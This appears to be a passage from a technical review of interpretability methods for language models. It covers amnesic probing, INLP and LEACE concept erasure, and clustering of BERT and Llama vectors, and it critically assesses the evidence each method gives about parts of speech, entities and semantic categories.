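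The method is still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the same online code to measure description length.

### Removing a label from the vectors

A label can be easy to read from a vector even if the rest of the model ignores it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a label by removing it:

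1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. If it used only the first of two coordinates, the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4).
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a classifier is at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the changed vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

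Steps 1 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Removing almost anything from a vector can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, in per cent, after directions were removed from BERT's last layer.

| Label | Visible words: intact | Label removed | Random removal | Hidden words: intact | Label removed | Random removal |
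|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 parts of speech | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| 12 parts of speech | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Entity types | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Starts of phrases | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |

The results for hidden words are more informative, because predicting a visible word mostly means repeating it. In both settings, removing information about parts of speech or entity types harmed prediction clearly more than random removal did.

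A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. A linear probe detected phrase starts in visible words with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing the information about phrase starts didn't make BERT's word predictions worse. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its word-prediction layer doesn't seem to need them.

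Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. They conclude that a high probing score doesn't show that the model uses the information. The conclusion is right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence. Six properties are very few, and their accuracies aren't comparable. The entity probe's 93.5% is only 7 points above the score for always guessing the most common label, while 89.5% on the 45 parts of speech is 76 points above. If we rank the properties by this margin instead, the correlation with the effect of removal is 0.77. Ranking the properties by the effect of removal also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738.

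With information on the 12 parts of speech removed, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Elazar and colleagues examined 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of them before the removal and for 3,982 afterwards. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

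Removing the directions that separate parts of speech could worsen BERT's predictions by removing information about particular words, rather than about word classes. "The" and "a" make up most determiner tokens, so the average determiner vector lies close to the vectors for these two words. Removing what distinguishes determiners therefore also removes much of what identifies "the". Predictions of nouns suffer less because the average noun vector isn't close to the vector for any particular noun. The experiment shows that BERT's predictions depend on directions that separate the parts of speech, but it doesn't show that BERT treats "determiner" as a category.

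A second control has the same ambiguity. Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back to the vectors and retrained the word-prediction layer. On visible words, accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech and 96.1% for entity types. But a layer that receives the label "determiner" has only a few words to choose from, and retraining can also repair unrelated damage.

### A few directions for agreement

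If a label occupies only a few directions, removing hundreds damages the vectors unnecessarily. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) used a linear map to reduce each vector to d numbers, trained a nonlinear probe on those numbers, and looked for the smallest d that kept accuracy within five points of the best.

The probe needed between 4 dimensions of BERT's vectors at layer 0 and 10 at layer 12 to predict the 45 parts of speech. It needed between 26 and 256 to predict the random control labels. The probe can therefore distinguish most real tags using a few directions shared by many words, while random labels require much more detail about individual words.

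They then removed such directions and tested subject-verb agreement on sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", in which "senators" might mislead the model. The test had 39 basic sentences, each in four versions. They hid either the subject or the verb and changed only the last-layer vector at the hidden word's position. Three directions were enough to distinguish kinds of verb, and four were enough for kinds of noun.

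Removing the noun directions made BERT worse at choosing between noun forms such as "author" and "authors", but hardly affected its choice of verb form. Removing the verb directions mainly made it worse at choosing verb forms. BERT still predicted the right word class nearly as often, as the table of average probabilities shows.

| Directions removed | Any noun as subject | Any verb in the verb's place |
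|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Noun directions | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Verb directions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Noun directions found by INLP | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Verb directions found by INLP | 0.82 | 0.38 |

This is more convincing than a comparison with random directions, because the two removals act as controls for each other. If either removal had simply damaged the vector, it should have made both choices worse. The experiment shows that BERT uses these few directions to select the form once the vector is complete. It can't show how BERT computed which form agrees, because only the word-prediction layer comes after the last layer.

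### Too much or too little

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that INLP also removes useful information unrelated to the label. This is likely, since Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions for the 45 parts of speech, from vectors with only 768 dimensions.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that INLP failed the random control. Removing 765 directions with INLP left accuracy on visible words at 14.6%, while removing 765 random directions left it at 4.9%.

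But this comparison was unfair to INLP. In the version with hidden words, INLP removed 900 directions, but many overlapped, so the vectors lost only about 440 dimensions, whereas 900 random directions would remove all 768. The failed control shows that INLP had removed too much for a useful comparison, not that parts of speech matter less than random information.

INLP can also remove too little, because it targets only what a linear classifier can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had made the label linearly readable again, either from a nonlinear trace of it or from the other words.

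Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They changed BERT's information about whether the subject of a hidden verb was singular or plural, then used separate probes to check the result. Completeness measures how fully the target information changed. Selectivity, which is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, measures how well other information survived. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

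At the last layer, INLP, which erases the distinction between "singular" and "plural", scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which changes "singular" to "plural" instead, scored 1.00 and 0.72, even though it used the same classifiers.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in erasure itself. "The boys" is a natural counterpart to "the boy", but no English subject is neither singular nor plural, and no word lacks a part of speech. An erased vector may therefore be unlike anything BERT or the checking probes processed in training, and INLP's low completeness could be partly due to errors by those probes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same two criteria to Llama and Pythia models as well.

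### Erasing only the differences between averages

*LEACE* (2023) introduced an erasure method that changes the vectors as little as possible. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. This holds for the usual convex loss functions.

One direction of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if we replaced every vector in the class with the class average. If all classes have the same average, this replacement gives the classifier the same input for every class, so it can't distinguish them.

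The method therefore only has to make the averages equal:

r(**x**) = **x** − W⁺PW(**x** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average of all vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P selects the directions along which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

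Mean projection is an older and simpler alternative. It removes the directions between each class average and the average of the remaining classes, without rescaling. The table compares the methods on the 45 parts of speech with words visible. Accuracy with intact vectors was 94.1%.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy, label removed | Accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2020 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
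| INLP, 2025 | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection, 2025 | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE, 2025 | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

After LEACE, a new linear probe got only 16.3% of tags right, close to the 13.2% from always guessing the most common tag. BERT's predictions do depend on the removed directions, but much less than the 2020 results suggested. This is also true for hidden words, where removing the 12 broader parts of speech lowered accuracy by 24 points with INLP, 8 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of INLP's effect probably came from damage to other information, although mean projection and LEACE may leave nonlinear information that BERT can still use.

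Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't repeat the entity experiment because the data were unavailable. They thought repeating it was unlikely to be informative, since INLP had given no clear result for entity types. But in the 2020 figures, removing entity types lowered accuracy by over 8 points more than random removal did, for both visible and hidden words. It is unclear how much of that difference a more precise method would find.

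*LEACE* also reports the effect of removing parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, with words visible. Removal had little effect below layer 8 and the most effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes read parts of speech best around layer 6. BERT may still start using parts of speech in lower layers, because later layers can restore a label that was removed early. After layer 11, almost no layers remain to restore it.

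Erasing the label at every layer prevents most of this repair. The same study did this in Llama and Pythia, another left-to-right family. It started at the bottom layer and fitted each erasure to vectors that the earlier erasures had already changed. The table shows the average loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Random removal | LEACE | Word frequencies only |
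|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| Llama 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The damage is large in every model. In Pythia 12B it is too large to come only from a loss of grammar, because the model does worse than guessing from word frequencies, which requires no context. The amount of damage also depends on the method. An older technique that doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in a vector raised the loss of Llama 7B to 3.24.

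*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out a gap in the guarantee, which is that a linear score can still rank tokens in a way that reveals something about their class even when the class averages are equal. The paper also describes SPLINCE, a newer method that gives the same guarantee as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the main task's labels.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, concludes that intervention studies provide preliminary evidence that models represent syntactic features. For parts of speech, the main reason for caution is that the control removes random directions. Forty-five random directions out of 768 hold on average about 6% of the variation in the vectors, while the average vectors for nouns, verbs and determiners probably differ along some of the directions with the most variation. Removing almost any high-variation directions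 might do more damage than removing random ones.

A stricter control would use LEACE to erase the random labels of a control task. Common words like "the" would make the average vectors for those labels differ too. If erasing the random labels did as much harm as erasing the real tags, the damage would reflect the loss of information about individual words. If it did much less, that would be better evidence that BERT depends on something that words in a grammatical class share.

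## What fixed categories leave out

Even a perfect probe can test only for the labels it was given. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists this as one of the method's limits and concludes that probes are mainly useful when researchers already expect certain properties to matter. The five kinds of label also overlap, so good scores on all five are not five separate findings.

### Labels that predict one another

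Some of the overlap is deliberate. Abzianidze and Bos say that semantic tagging includes classifying names, and seven of their tags cover dates and clock times, which also have types in OntoNotes. Their event tags record tense, as the Penn verb tags do. A vector that encodes the tense of "closed" or the type of "Paris" therefore helps a probe on two tests.

Other overlaps are regularities of English. Most proper nouns belong to a name, and a word's class gives a rough idea of its depth.

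The invented counts below, for a text of 1,000 tokens, show how a probe for one label can succeed by reading another.

| | Person | Place | Organisation | Outside any name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun | 40 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 110 |
| Any other word | 0 | 5 | 20 | 865 | 890 |

A probe can seem to detect names even when the vector encodes only whether a word is a proper noun. If it labels every proper noun "in a name" and everything else "outside", it is right for 95 + 865 = 960 tokens, or 96%, compared with 88% for labelling every token "outside". The probe mislabels words like "Friday", a proper noun that CoNLL-2003 doesn't count as a name, and the "of" in "Bank of England".

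If a probe that uses only the part of speech also has to give the entity type, it does best by calling every proper noun a person, and its accuracy drops to 90.5%. On the proper nouns alone, it gets 40 of 110 right, or 36%. A probe that does much better than 36% on these tokens must be using more than the part of speech. Another remedy is to give the probe the part of speech directly, as conditional probing does with the word, and measure how much the vector adds.

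The overlap also complicates comparisons between layers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, semantic tags and parts of speech peaked at the same layer of BERT. That may reflect how BERT processes meaning, or it may only reflect that the two label sets mostly mark the same distinctions.

### Inside the classes and between the words

A label doesn't distinguish among the words it covers. For example, every cardinal number has the same Penn tag. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, sorted vectors from BERT's last layer into clusters and found decimal numbers in percentages ("9.6%") in one cluster and those in sums of money ("9.6 billion Euros") in another. A part-of-speech probe could get the same score whether or not BERT made this distinction.

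Labels are also all-or-nothing, but many categories have more and less typical members. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings from three classic psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with over 40 language models. They clustered each model's vectors and measured how well the clusters agreed with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer.

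Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for a more typical bird points in a direction closer to the vector for "bird". The rank correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT's input embeddings and below 0.15 for most left-to-right models. The models' vectors therefore match human judgments fairly well on what belongs to a category, but much less on how typical it is. The paper concludes that models sacrifice nuance for compression, but the test doesn't establish this, because a vector could encode typicality in ways other than similarity to the category's name. A probe trained on the ratings might find it in another direction.

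The five kinds of label also leave out relations between words, such as which person a pronoun refers to. A model could match every pronoun to the wrong person without changing its five scores.

### Letting the vectors propose the groups

In clustering, researchers group the vectors first and look for labels afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences of news. They dropped closed-class words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. Their procedure puts each token in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance, until 1,000 clusters remain. They count a cluster as matching a human label if at least 90% of its tokens have that label.

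| Human labels | Matching clusters in BERT's last layer |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 29.7% |
| Capitalisation | 22.9% |
| Semantic tags | 9.6% |
| Categories of combinatory categorial grammar | 8.7% |
| Phrase chunks | 6.3% |
| WordNet (a database of word meanings) | 3.9% |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5% |

One cluster can match several kinds of label. When the researchers merged the part-of-speech labels into nine broad classes, the share for those labels rose to 50%.

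Annotators examined 279 of the clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. They needed 174 labels to describe them, 152 of which concerned meaning. Some clusters contained only land animals, others only sea animals or only place names in Germany. Among the clusters that matched no standard label, one mixed several verb forms, one mixed singular and plural words for foods and plants, one held compound words, and one was a group nobody could explain.

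Some groupings were unwelcome. One cluster combined "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", and even included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff who found an error in benefits. No part-of-speech or entity probe would have revealed this association.

The match with parts of speech is easy to overrate. A cluster of footballers' names counts as a match because the names are all proper nouns, even if they were grouped together because they belong to footballers. The figure for semantic tags is misleadingly low because the data excluded closed-class words such as "every", "no" and "herself", for which semantic tags differ most from parts of speech.

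*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, extended the method to seven models and averaged the matches over all layers. The table gives the percentage of clusters that match the original tags and the percentage that match broader groups of those tags.

| Model | Any label | Parts of speech | Broad parts of speech | Semantic tags | Broad semantic tags |
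|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 | 17 | 39 | 10 | 18 |
| BERT (with capitals) | 47.2 | 13 | 42 | 7 | 15 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 26 | 53 | 16 | 26 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4 | 24 | 47 | 11 | 21 |

(The paper's formula for a match divides by the size of the human class, but the text implies division by the size of the cluster. Only the second makes sense, since no cluster of a few hundred tokens could hold 90% of all nouns.)

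BERT's share for parts of speech is much lower here than the earlier 29.7%, probably because the average includes the lower layers, where few clusters match. The increase from detailed to broad tags is the clearest result. BERT's vectors often group verbs by meaning without separating "think" from "thought", which the Penn tags put in separate classes.

Sajjad and colleagues say that combinations of up to three detailed tags explain a majority of the clusters, but their figures support this only for the two multilingual models. For BERT, the total is 38% (13 + 11 + 14). Allowing more tags also makes it easier for a cluster to match, so part of the increase comes from the looser rule.

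They also found that over 98% of the clusters that matched on capitalisation were clusters of names. "Capitalised", "proper noun" and "named entity" can therefore all describe the same group, and a table of matches can't show which, if any, explains why the vectors cluster together.

Parts of speech and semantic tags generally matched best in the upper layers, around layers 8 to 10, while WordNet's groups matched best near the bottom. This order doesn't fit the idea that meaning comes last, but WordNet sorts words without regard to their sentence, so layer 0 already contains the information needed to match its groups.

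### Between a probe and a clustering

Plain clustering finds whatever varies most in the vectors, which may have nothing to do with the question. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, therefore gave their probe a hint. They told it which phrases were names but not their types, and let it divide the names into up to 32 hidden classes:

P(name) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(**w**ᵢ · **x**))

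Here **x** represents the phrase, each **w**ᵢ holds the weights for one hidden class, and σ turns the total into a probability. Two extra terms in the training loss encourage the probe to use many classes and to assign each phrase clearly to one. Because the probe never receives the types, it can reproduce them only if they are prominent in the vectors.

On the larger BERT, the hidden classes agreed with the OntoNotes types with an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on the type labels. This version of F1 compares which phrases each grouping puts together. BERT's classes captured dates fairly well, at 0.70, but often grouped people with countries and nationalities. ELMo's classes separated people much better, at 0.81. In both models, numbers up to about seven were grouped with words like "first" and "second", and larger numbers formed a different group. OntoNotes instead separates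 cardinals from ordinals.

An ordinary probe can separate people from countries in BERT, but that boundary is not among the most prominent. Types such as events, laws and languages hardly emerged, with scores of 0.03 or less. Michael and colleagues point out that their method can miss structure that exists, so these low scores aren't evidence that BERT lacks those types. They also note that the method's successes are more informative than its failures.

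### Clusters in larger models

The most detailed recent comparison is *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026). They took up to 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences, compressed each token's vector to 50 numbers, and looked for clusters, meaning dense regions of at least 50 tokens. Unlike the earlier method, theirs doesn't have to assign every token to a cluster. Across nine models, the median share of tokens in a cluster was 45%, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones.

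A language model then labelled each cluster as syntactic, semantic or mixed. In Qwen3 8B, 53.2% were syntactic and 39.8% semantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, 45.1% were syntactic and 45.7% semantic. In both models, purely syntactic clusters became less common in the later layers and mixed ones more common.

Specht and colleagues say that syntax dominates the clusters through most of the network, though that description fits Qwen better than Llama. They see partial agreement with the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT. The agreement is loose because more than half of the tokens in later layers belong to no cluster, and a label such as "semantic" covers anything from a topic to a type of name.

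Much current work is about making clustering practical. Merging clusters step by step needs memory that grows with the square of the number of tokens, reaching about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 BERT vectors. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe the usual alternative, k-means, as fast but sometimes producing less coherent clusters. They learn a fixed set of representative vectors instead, which takes about as much computation as k-means.

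Clustering can also suggest categories in fields where labelling is less established. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) found a group of mathematical functions, such as "abs", "max" and "floor", and a group of variable names that shared only a final "1".

### The case for deciding in advance

A major advantage of fixed labels is that they can prove a researcher wrong. The pipeline hypothesis predicted that semantic tags would peak in higher layers than parts of speech, and in BERT they did not. Clusters provide no such prediction to test. Researchers have to interpret them afterwards, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes for most methods that find concepts without labels, and people find interpretations easily.

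In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron (a single number in a vector) can seem to encode different things depending on which texts are used to examine it. They looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for individual neurons in BERT's last-layer sentence vectors. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels suggested a third pattern.

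Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons they examined. They also found one for 82% of randomly chosen directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. The patterns in the text were real, but they were not evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by noting that similar sentences tend to lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction share a theme. Clusters rely on this closeness and are less prone to the illusion than single neurons, but their interpretation can still change with the text.

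The instructions given to the interpreter can add to the problem. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) sorts 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters in 12 groups. It instructs the interpreter to name the theme that the clusters in each group share, and to use names that contrast. Such instructions would produce a tidy list of names for almost any clustering.

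The number of clusters is a choice as well. Dalvi, Sajjad and their colleagues tried two standard methods for finding the best number. One gave no clear answer and tended towards ever smaller clusters, while the other gave just ten clusters. They chose 1,000 by inspection. Very small clusters inflate the number of matches, because a cluster that contains only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". Results with 600 clusters were similar, which supports the trends but doesn't show that any one cluster is a natural unit.

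Fixed labels also make models comparable. A tag means the same thing for BERT and Llama, whereas a cluster found in one model has no counterpart in another. A person can also check a disputed token's label against written guidelines.

The two approaches can work in sequence. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new tokens to the clusters they had labelled, kept only its most confident predictions, and produced a dataset of nearly a million tokens with 174 labels. Researchers can use those labels to probe other models, but probing BERT itself with them would be circular, since BERT's vectors defined the classes.

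### English news and other languages

The data limits both approaches. The Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, CoNLL-2003 and the sentences that Dalvi and Sajjad clustered are all news, which helps to explain why so many sports teams appear.

Different kinds of text occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that could usually tell which of four collections a sentence came from. They also checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. It did for 27.0% of pairs of words and neurons in novels and 22.7% in one set of Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both, compared with the 6.1% expected by chance if the two collections were unrelated. A boundary that a probe learns from newspapers may therefore not hold for other kinds of text, and testing on held-out newspaper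 sentences can't reveal this.

In other languages, the labels may fit less well. Abzianidze and Bos based the event tags on English, German, Dutch and Italian. Abzianidze and colleagues report that copying syntactic analyses from English failed for almost all the Japanese sentences in the Parallel Meaning Bank, and that copying semantic tags left gaps. They expect some languages to need new tags. Copying labels from English also favours distinctions that English makes. Turkish, for instance, has a past-tense ending for events the speaker did not witness, and no English word has a tag for that meaning.

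The clues that link one label to another also differ between languages. Capital letters mark names in English, but German capitalises all nouns and Japanese has no capitals. A probe that uses capitals to find names in English needs other information in Japanese, so a lower score there could reflect the writing system more than the model.

In the study by Sajjad and colleagues, multilingual models matched human labels more often than the other models did, even though the text was English. The researchers suggest that training on many languages is harder and forces a model to learn more about grammar. The higher match for parts of speech supports this. But much of the overall lead comes from clusters of words that share a string of letters. These made up up to 48% of clusters because multilingual models split words into smaller pieces.

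Specht and colleagues tested directly whether clusters are shared across languages. They clustered English and Mandarin text together, then measured how much the clusters in a sentence overlapped with those in its translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also measured the overlap between randomly paired sentences.

| Model | True translations | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
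| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 |

Most of the overlap appears even between unrelated sentences. Sentences that are translations of each other overlap slightly more in Llama and Qwen, but hardly more in GPT-2, whose training text was mainly English. A probe with one tag list for both languages would not show how small this extra overlap is, because it can learn a separate region for each language's nouns and give both the same name. What the languages share is also unclear from the clusters, because much of the extra overlap comes from clusters without a label. Specht and colleagues suggest that punctuation and sentence structure may account for some of the rest.
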